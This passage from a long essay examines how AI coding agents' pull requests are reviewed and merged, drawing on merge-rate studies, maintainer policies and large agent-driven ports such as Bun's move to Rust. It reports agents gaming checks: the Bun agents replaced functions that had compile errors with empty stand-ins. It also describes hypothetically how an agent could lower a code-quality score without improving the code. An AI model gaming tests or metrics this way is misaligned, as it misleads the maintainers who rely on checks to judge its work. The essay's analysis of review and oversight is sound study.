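| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 | 11.2% → 11.2% | $0.66 → $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 | 10.7% → 9.2% | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 | 14.8% → 9.2% | $1.51 → $1.68 |

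Agents with the prompt passed no more stages than those without it, and they cost more to run. GPT-5.5 passed 11 fewer of the 196 stages with the prompt. If these scores measured how easy the code was to extend, the prompt should have helped at later stages. However, the extra instructions may have distracted the agents from the specification, which could have hidden a benefit. The prompt also generally didn't stop the scores from getting worse over time, though GPT-5.4's improved from the first stage to the last.

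Snorkel AI's leaderboard doesn't settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both wrote code with less erosion and verbosity at a higher effort setting than at medium effort, but Astra passed three more stages and Opus passed three fewer. Astra's verbosity was 0.158, below the human average in the study, yet the leaderboard also lists 83% of its lines as matching wasteful patterns. Verbosity as defined can't be lower than that share, so at least one of the figures must mean something else.

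Orlanski and colleagues didn't show the agents their scores. An agent that can see a score and revise until it passes can improve the number without improving the program. For example, suppose a program has two functions, one with 36 lines and a complexity of 12, the other with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Their weights are 72 and 16, so erosion is 72/88, or 82%. If the agent cuts the first function in half and calls the pieces `step_one` and `step_two`, neither has a complexity above 10, and erosion falls to zero. But a programmer still has to understand the same decisions, and now has to follow them across two functions.

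Reducing duplication can also make code harder to maintain. Two delivery rules may look alike only by coincidence. If the agent merges them into one function to lower the score, a later change to one rule will also change the other.

A quality score is therefore better used to flag a patch for review than to decide whether to accept it. For example, CI could flag a patch that copies twenty lines or pushes a function's complexity above 10, and a person could decide whether it matters. Reviewers already remove redundant code from agents' patches, and they can use these warnings to see where to start. Hiding some of the measures from the agent preserves their value, as it does with held-out tests.

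Measuring the work of changing the code is more direct. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial of this kind, with the time developers took as one of the outcomes. Few teams could run a trial for every patch, but they can try a small version on important code. Before merging the express delivery feature, a reviewer could ask a fresh agent to raise the free-shipping limit to $60 and see how many places it has to edit. If it has to edit two, the shop can remove the duplicate before anyone forgets it exists.

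## Why must maintainers still review changes that pass?

Suppose a small statistics library gets a pull request that a stranger made with an agent. It changes `median` to skip missing values, includes good tests and passes every CI check. The maintainer still has to decide whether to merge it. Users might prefer an error to a median that silently ignores half their data. The new code might belong in an existing function for cleaning data. Another contributor may have sent the same change last week. If the code causes trouble in a year, someone will have to repair it, and the stranger may be gone by then.

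### How many passing patches would maintainers merge?

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Four active maintainers took part, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from pytest and the documentation tool Sphinx. They reviewed 296 patches written for SWE-bench Verified tasks by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

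The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of judgment. METR therefore expresses every score as a share of the human result. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be 50%. On this scale, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader (standard error 2.7), and maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points.

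The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than 3.5, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the issue. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests and more had only quality problems, and Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. METR's "half" includes correct patches that a maintainer would want rewritten, so it isn't comparable with the roughly one in five patches that earlier audits judged wrong.

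The comparison with human changes is uneven. Each agent had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some changes that their own projects had merged, and they reviewed old issues without CI results. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

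METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the grader. It checked this on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. But it didn't choose those patches at random, and the audits of unfair tests suggest that valid patches fail more often than this. If so, the real gap is smaller than 24.2 points. The share of passing patches that maintainers would merge isn't affected, because it doesn't include failing patches.

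The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so some of the variation may come from the reviewers rather than the projects.

It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, but the standard error is 5.5, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

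### Do newer models do better?

Commenters on the forum post *Are LLMs not getting better?* object that METR's sample stops just before a jump in quality they noticed with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One of them adds that what counts as "mergeable" depends on the project. In a one-person project, this commenter merges every pull request from an agent and deals with the problems later, accepting worse code in exchange for speed.

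The closest test of newer models is FrontierCode, which Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, released in June 2026. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines held-out tests with the maintainers' criteria, such as clean style and following the project's conventions.

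Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Claude Opus 4.8, the best model on the hardest subset at launch, scored 13.4%. This can't confirm or refute METR's result, because the subset is hard by design and a patch can score zero for failing the tests. The figure therefore doesn't show how many *passing* patches a maintainer would reject.

### What do the tests leave undecided?

The maintainers in METR's study didn't have to ask whether anybody wanted the change, because every SWE-bench task comes from an issue that a project chose to fix. In everyday work, maintainers often have to ask this first.

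In *Stay away from my trash!* (2026), Steve Ruiz, who created the drawing tool tldraw, describes a script that used Claude to turn his hurried notes about bugs into full reports. If a note was too vague, Claude sometimes described a bug that didn't exist. Strangers gave these reports to their own agents, which sent pull requests to fix the imaginary bugs. In the past nobody would have bothered, because the notes looked careless and a fix took real work. Ruiz would have checked that a report made sense before writing any code, but the strangers didn't know enough to do that.

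Other requests addressed real issues and passed their tests and checks, but ignored the patterns in the rest of the code. Ruiz repaired one or two by telling his own agent which existing helpers and interface components to use, and concluded that starting from scratch would have been easier.

He contrasts this with one of his first contributions, a set of new arrowheads for the drawing program Excalidraw. The maintainers closed his first pull request and told him to discuss the idea. The hard part was deciding how a user should choose a different head for each end of an arrow. After several rounds of design work, writing the final code took little effort.

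Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird web browser project, is mainly concerned with responsibility. In *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*, Kling (2026) says a large patch used to be a reasonable sign of good faith because it took a lot of effort. It no longer is, because work that looks like a serious contribution has become much easier to produce, and attackers have patiently earned maintainers' trust in order to abuse it. A change also has to fit the architecture and survive later rewriting. Whether or not a person typed the code, Kling says what matters is "who is responsible for it once it enters the browser."

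### How do agents' pull requests fare?

Many studies use AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. It identifies them by the agents' accounts, labels and commit data, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes. Most researchers work with a subset of 33,596 from projects with at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) gives the results by agent:

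| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% |

Across the five agents, 71.5% of the pull requests were merged, but Codex submitted almost two-thirds of all the requests. The other four agents had a combined merge rate of 51%. These agents date from 2025. The table is a poor guide to which one writes better code, because merge rates also depend on how the work is submitted. Copilot opens a pull request by itself after a maintainer assigns it an issue, so its failures are on record. If a person checks an agent's work first and submits only the good attempts, the merge rate rises even though the agent hasn't improved.

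More popular projects seem to merge a smaller share of agents' pull requests. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that 21.6% of AIDev pull requests were closed without merging, so projects merged about 77% of those they had decided on. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers only projects with at least 500 stars, the merged share is 61%.

Projects sometimes merge changes that nobody has reviewed. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects at first merged more than half of agents' pull requests without review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for human pull requests. Some projects apparently decide what to review by risk, since they skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. The reviewer may also be a program. *CodeHealth Predicts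 the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in projects using these agents.

### Are they merged less often than human ones?

Maintainers usually merge agents' pull requests less often than human ones in the same project, but overall merge rates don't always show this. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers changes to the files that configure servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of human requests, 76.3% of requests that disclosed an agent's involvement and 87.4% of agent requests that didn't disclose it. Compared with human requests to the same project, however, the merge rate was 10.4 percentage points lower for disclosed agent requests and 4.0 points lower for undisclosed ones.

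Agents can have a higher overall merge rate than humans, despite a lower rate in each project, if they send most of their work to lenient projects. Suppose one project merges 90% of human requests and 86% of agents' requests, while a stricter one merges 60% of human requests and 56% of agents'. If agents send nine-tenths of their requests to the lenient project and humans split theirs evenly, the overall merge rate is 83% for agents and 75% for humans.

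Reviewers may distrust requests that disclose an agent, but these requests may also differ from the others in the agents used or the kind of work. Reviewers rarely give distrust as a reason for rejection. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that a lack of confidence in AI-written code accounted for only 0.2% of the agents' requests it examined. A comparison cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) also rules out the explanation that worse programmers use agents, because the same people had their Claude Code requests merged less often than their own work in the same projects.

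Faulty code explains only some of the rejections. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* classified a sample of 600 rejected pull requests by hand and found that 38% had never had a human review and 23% duplicated other work. Failed builds and tests were another common reason, and most merged requests had few or no failed checks. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a study in which functional failures were the most common reason for rejection, but that study covered only rejected requests with review comments, so it left out those that nobody had answered.

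Some failures have little to do with programming. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) lists 23 bug fixes that failed because of the agent or its provider. In one case, Copilot had reached its request limit.

When agents' requests are merged, they tend to be merged faster than human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds this, along with more comments per request, but both differences are negligible. Speed is weak evidence of quality, because the change may have been simple or nobody may have looked closely.

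*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects merged 28.3% of agents' pull requests almost at once, and that these were typically small changes. Requests that needed discussion did worse, and agents sometimes stopped responding after a reviewer commented. How often this happens is uncertain, since the paper gives 3.8% of rejected requests with human feedback in one place and 10% in another.

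### Who repairs a change after the merge?

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked agents' merged requests for 30 days and found that 22.9% were followed by a possible fix and 4.5% by a fix that the researchers verified. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times those for human requests in the same projects. If 4.5% is the right baseline, the human rate would be about 2.8%, so the absolute difference is small. But half of the fixes arrived within a week, and 30 days is too short to reveal most long-term maintenance problems.

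In 69.6% of the verified fixes for agents' changes, the agent that made the change also wrote the fix. This partly eases the worry that nobody will maintain the code, but a person still has to notice the problem, start the agent and decide whether to merge the fix.

### What have projects done about the load?

In *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*, the maintainers of Joplin, a note-taking app, say that outside contributions used to save them time because writing a feature took longer than reviewing it. Now, they say, reviewing often takes much longer than writing.

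Suppose a review takes half an hour and one in ten outside pull requests is worth merging. Each merged change then takes the maintainers five hours of reviewing. If a maintainer with an agent could make the same change in an hour, the project would save time by closing every outside pull request unread. The two options take the same time only if half of the pull requests are worth merging. Ruiz draws this conclusion for tldraw, which automatically closes pull requests from outsiders. He still wants their bug reports and ideas, and he and his team write code with AI.

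In June 2026, Ladybird closed all open public pull requests and began accepting code only from its maintainers. According to Latent Space's *PR not welcome*, other projects treat an outside request as a suggestion. If the team wants the change, its own agents design and write it.

Reviewing newcomers' work takes time, but it is also how projects find future maintainers. *Contribution policy 2026*, from the game engine Godot, makes this point. Godot's reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching someone, and they find it demoralising when their comments go to a machine instead. Godot still wants newcomers, but they need permission to attempt a new feature until they have had more than three pull requests merged. It bans autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code, and contributors must disclose any smaller use of AI in their code. The policy relies on people being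 honest about this, which may be optimistic.

GitHub has added controls for projects that want something less drastic. In February 2026, it let maintainers switch off pull requests or restrict them to collaborators (GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*). In June, it let them limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once. Projects can set the limit from 1 to 1,000 and exempt people they trust. The GRASS mapping software project chose 20 to avoid bothering existing collaborators (Choinière, *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, 2026). Later that month, GitHub also let projects restrict who can file issues (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026).

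In GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a developer of AutoGPT says the limit on pull requests has made the team want to review them again. But GitHub chose which testimonials to include, and it acknowledges that a limit within one project doesn't stop people from sending requests to hundreds of projects. Ruiz had found authors with dozens of requests across dozens of projects.

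### When does AI help maintainers?

Ladybird's maintainers gained from agents before they closed the project to outside code. Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests* (2026) reports that in February, Kling used Claude Code and Codex to translate part of the browser into Rust. The roughly 25,000 lines took two weeks instead of several months. He chose what to translate and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new code also had to produce byte-for-byte the same output as the old, so differential testing could cover much of the checking. Few outside contributions have such a clear purpose or such a good reference for correct output.

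The curl project, which makes a program for transferring data over the internet, has had more mixed results. In 2019 it began paying people who reported security flaws, and by 2025 it was receiving many reports of invented flaws. According to LWN, Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, first added a form asking reporters to declare their use of AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He also tried banning reporters, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and the project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026 (Stenberg, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

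Then the reports improved. Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April almost all of them involved AI, but they no longer described invented flaws. About 15–16% identified a real vulnerability, about the same share as before the flood, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Developers from projects including Firefox, Django and the Linux kernel told him they saw the same trend.

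In May, curl was getting more than one vulnerability report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At one a day, the team would confirm about one vulnerability a week and investigate five or six other reports. A maintainer can quickly dismiss an obviously made-up report, but a long and plausible one needs careful study even if it turns out to be wrong. Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

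In July the project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg (2026) says in *What the bliss taught us* that the maintainers felt relief within days and spent some of the time reviewing pull requests that had been waiting. No emergency came up during the break, though he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had benefited.

curl's maintainers use several AI tools to search their own code. Stenberg describes one batch of 45 findings, of which 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and 4 were of no use. If the maintainers had followed the advice in one of those four, they would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The next version of curl, due on 14 October 2026, will fix 22 vulnerabilities, and the team brought the release forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending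 curl vulnerabilities*).

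## How much human checking time do automated checks save?

Suppose a programmer needs 20 minutes to review a patch. If the programmer reads every attempt an agent makes, finding one correct patch takes 1/*p* reviews on average, where *p* is the share of attempts that are correct. If tests run first and the programmer reads only the attempts that pass, it takes 1/*q* reviews, where *q* is the share of passing work that is correct. With the error rates used earlier (*a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.05), the figures are:

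| Share of attempts that are correct | Reviews per correct patch, reading everything | Reviews per correct patch, reading only passes | Time saved per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.67 | 1.14 | 11 minutes |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.9 | 2 hours 22 minutes |

The tests save the most checking time on hard tasks, but a pass is also least reliable on those tasks. The programmer still rejects about two patches there for each one they accept.

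The saving of more than two hours is probably too high, because it assumes that a programmer takes 20 minutes to reject every wrong patch. If the patches that fail the tests were so obviously broken that the programmer could reject each in two minutes, reading every patch on the hard tasks would take about 70 minutes per correct patch, compared with 58 for reading only the patches that pass. Tests therefore save a lot of time only if they catch faults that a person would be slow to find.

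The number of reviews depends on *a* and *b* only through the factor (1 − *b*)/*a*. The tests that Claude Opus 5 wrote from issues had almost the same factor, so they would save about the same number of reviews. But they falsely reject patches more often, so they would require more attempts. At *p* = 0.6, getting an accepted correct patch would take about 2.5 attempts instead of 1.75. These estimates apply only if nobody investigates the failures and the tests don't share the misreadings in the patches.

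### When does skipping the review pay?

A team could also merge every passing patch unread. This saves time on average if

(1 − *q*) × cost of an error < cost of a review

When *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.877, so with 20-minute reviews an error must take less than about 2.7 hours to fix. When *p* is 0.1, it must take less than about 31 minutes. A wrong label on an internal page may be that quick to fix, but a fault that corrupts customers' records won't be.

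Measured review times vary widely. In the *Suggestion Bot* (2023) experiment, people took just over seven minutes on average to inspect a pull request. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers took 42 minutes, including time spent running the program and its tests. If we use these figures instead of 20 minutes, the limit on the time lost to an error at *p* = 0.6 becomes 57 minutes for the first and 5.7 hours for the second.

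The condition also assumes a faultless reviewer. Reviewers miss things, and in the experiment mentioned earlier, people marked half of a tool's wrong guesses about a program as right. If a reviewer catches only half of the wrong patches, a review prevents half as much harm, and the limit doubles from 2.7 to 5.4 hours. At *p* = 0.6, such a reviewer would still reduce the share of merged patches that are wrong from 12% to 7%. At *p* = 0.1, however, almost half of the patches that passed both the tests and the review would be wrong.

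Some reviewers never look at the code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One AI reviewer found an apparent code fault that would make a paper's core data wrong. The scientist assessing that review commented that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find it.

It is unclear whether AI-written comments make human reviewers faster. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, people who started from an automatically generated review took an average of 56 or 57 minutes, depending on the kind of review, while people without one took 42. Those given a review had to read and check up to 14 reported issues. But *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened reviews by 23%. If that figure includes time spent waiting for a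 reviewer, the saving in working time could be smaller.

### What if an existing program can do the checking?

Some of the largest savings come from jobs where a trusted program or test suite already exists. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler for Anthropic in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, and can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor.

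While the agents were working through the test suites, each could pick a different failing test. But compiling Linux is one large task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random remainder with the new one. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the remainder. If it failed, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

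Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added continuous integration (CI). He also had to shorten the test output and offer a quick run on 1% or 10% of the tests, because an agent left alone would spend hours running tests without making progress.

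The compiler still couldn't build every project, and its assembler and linker were somewhat buggy. Its code for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so it used GCC for that stage. Even with all its optimisations switched on, it generated less efficient code than GCC with none. Carlini warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done, "when this is rarely the case". Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. According to Willison's (2026) summary of Lattner's review, AI is taking over manual rewrites and translations, while design and stewardship are becoming more important.

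A larger example is Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) says in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that this cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices, and estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner isn't a neutral judge, because he created Bun, which Anthropic bought in 2025, and used one of Anthropic's unreleased models for the translation.

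Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the team could run the same tests on the Zig and Rust versions. The tests make more than a million assertions on each of the three platforms for which Sumner gives figures. Agents fixed failures until every test passed on six platforms. Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled without errors but would have freed the same memory twice.

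Sumner still did a lot of checking. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, tried them on three files, and then monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. When he asked for code that compiled, the agents replaced functions that had compile errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this, since he generally corrected the process instead of the code. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running, tried commands by hand, and compared much of the Rust code with the Zig original.

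The translation introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build, but Rust omits everything inside `debug_assert!` from release builds. One such assertion contained the code that added a file to the list Bun uses to refresh a page during development, so the refresh worked in debug builds but sometimes failed in release builds. In another case, a leftover placeholder cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit.

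The nineteen regressions amount to about one per 28,000 lines of the original, counting only those known eight weeks after the merge. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. The team has since added fuzzing for all of Bun's parsers, which has led to about 15 pull requests that people review. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, which Willison confirmed by finding 563 Rust filenames inside the installed program.

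Sumner says he saved a year of work, but that saving depended on tests his team already had for Bun, which dates from 2021. A team without such a suite would have had to write one first or accept far less certainty about the result.

### What happened to reviewing inside one company?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company that paid for AI tools without limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

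| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer therefore rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Part of this increase might have happened without AI. When He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the gain was 1.46 times.

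The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Reviewers didn't cut back on detailed reviews. The percentages imply that the number of pull requests with written human comments rose by about two-thirds. But the number without any human review rose about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

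Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size, author and month. The slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish at the peak in 2025. That figure later fell because more work bypassed reviews with written human comments. For pull requests that did receive such comments, the same figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114, and was still about 73 in 2026.

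Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results suggest that the human reviews the company gave up had caught few serious faults, or that automated reviews caught enough such faults. But He and colleagues point out that their measures do not cover production incidents or the difficulty of later maintenance.

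Spending on Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If a reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $20, about as much as Claude Code costs per pull request.

### Do reviewers spend more time on AI-written changes elsewhere?

Reviewing code was already a large part of a developer's job before agents. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites figures of 3.2 hours a week at Google and a self-reported 6.4 hours in open-source projects. *Learning to Boost the Efficiency of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a German company where review took 13–25% of developers' time. If each review took 20 minutes, reviewing one developer's pull requests at the company studied by He and colleagues would have taken 7 hours a month before the target and almost 15 hours afterwards.

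Many teams limit this work by reviewing less. Of the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular projects, 61% have no recorded review, 23% have reviews only by agents, and 16% have reviews involving a person, who may be the one who started the agent, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026). In the average project in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involve anyone other than their author.

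Whether a pull request gets a human review may depend less on whether AI wrote it than on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. AI-written pull requests in these repositories were less likely than others to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few people who submit many AI-written pull requests may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written and other pull requests.

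When people do review AI-written code, they may need more rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code took 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds at their company, although reviewers there wrote about 9% more comments on AI-authored changes. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers ranked writing feedback lower among their uses of time for AI-authored requests than for human ones. The ranking doesn't show whether they spend more time in total on AI-authored requests.

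### How much of the extra code becomes finished software?

If people have to check, combine and release the code that agents write, output will grow more slowly than the amount of code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents increased commits by 180%, but increased the number of projects a developer worked on by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

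They explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its main parameter is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, output is limited by whichever is scarcer, and higher values mean that extra code can make up for missing human effort more easily. Their estimate is 0.25. For a single stage in which code *C* and human effort *H* have equal weight, this gives

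output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *C* and *H* both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Any larger increase requires more human effort. The equal weights are illustrative, but the gain from extra code alone is limited whatever the weights.

The number of releases may understate the gain, because a project that releases monthly may put more into each release. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally rose but total use of them in their first three months didn't. The additional apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

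### When does a check repay its cost?

Someone has to write the checks and keep them up to date. Suppose a good test takes two hours to write. Using the savings from the first table, it saves that much time by the first correct patch when *p* is 0.1, but not until the twelfth when *p* is 0.6. A test for one bug often helps select only one patch, but it can still protect later changes as part of the regression suite, as Bun's tests did.

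Maintenance can use up the savings. If a suite saves 11 minutes on each of ten patches a month, but updating it takes two hours a month, the team spends more time than it saves. Fixing bad tests is slow too. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took an average of 33 minutes per task, longer than the 20-minute review in the model. A suite that doesn't save time may still be worth having if it prevents expensive errors.

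How much effort a trustworthy check takes depends mainly on whether someone has already decided what the right output is. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the cases so far.

| Task | Source of the right answer | Cost of a trustworthy check | What people still have to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port or rewrite | The old program and its tests | Low if the tests are good | Differences between languages, very large inputs, release builds |
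| Faster version of existing code | The old version, plus a timing test | Low | Whether the test data resemble real use |
| Bug fix from a clear report | The report, plus existing tests | Low to moderate | Related cases and side effects |
| Database query or data analysis | Hand-worked examples and known totals | Moderate | Which data the question covers |
| New feature from a one-line ticket | The person who asked for it | High, because someone must first settle the details | Whether the feature does what they wanted |
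| Code that handles private data | A written policy and known attacks | High | Missing rules and new kinds of attack |
| Core component with a short, stable specification | A formal specification | High at first, then lower with each reuse | The specification and the code around the component |
| Code that is easy to change later | Future changes, which nobody knows yet | Very high | The design |

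An agent's speed helps most in the first two rows. In the fifth row, an agent may write the code in a minute, but someone such as the shop's owner still has to decide what the rule means.

### Is checking now the scarce resource?

He and colleagues conclude that human attention and judgment become the bottleneck once code is easy to write. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the bottleneck is "everything after the code". It contrasts a 741% increase in lines of code with a 20% increase in releases. These are Demirer and colleagues' figures for interactive agents alone.

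The releases in Demirer and colleagues' study depend on planning and coordination as well as checking, and the flat app usage they found suggests that attracting users may be a separate limit. A company that doubled its number of reviewers might release more apps without any increase in usage.

The need for human review may also be smaller than the review load suggests. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with human comments almost halved without an obvious rise in faults. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* reports slightly faster merging of agents' pull requests on GitHub in every quarter it covers. That is hard to reconcile with a growing queue everywhere, unless many of those changes were merged unread.

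AI agents can do part of the checking, as in the Bun translation, where two agents reviewed each change. This works best when a reviewer can tell what is correct from the original program or the code itself. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for bugs planted in Python functions. They found bugs that broke an industry convention between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the function and the model. A reviewer may notice from the arithmetic alone that a flat tax rate has replaced tax brackets, but can't tell from the code that an insurer should divide a premium by the actual number of days in the year instead of always using 365. Once someone who knows the business writes that rule down, an ordinary test for a leap year can check it on every later change.
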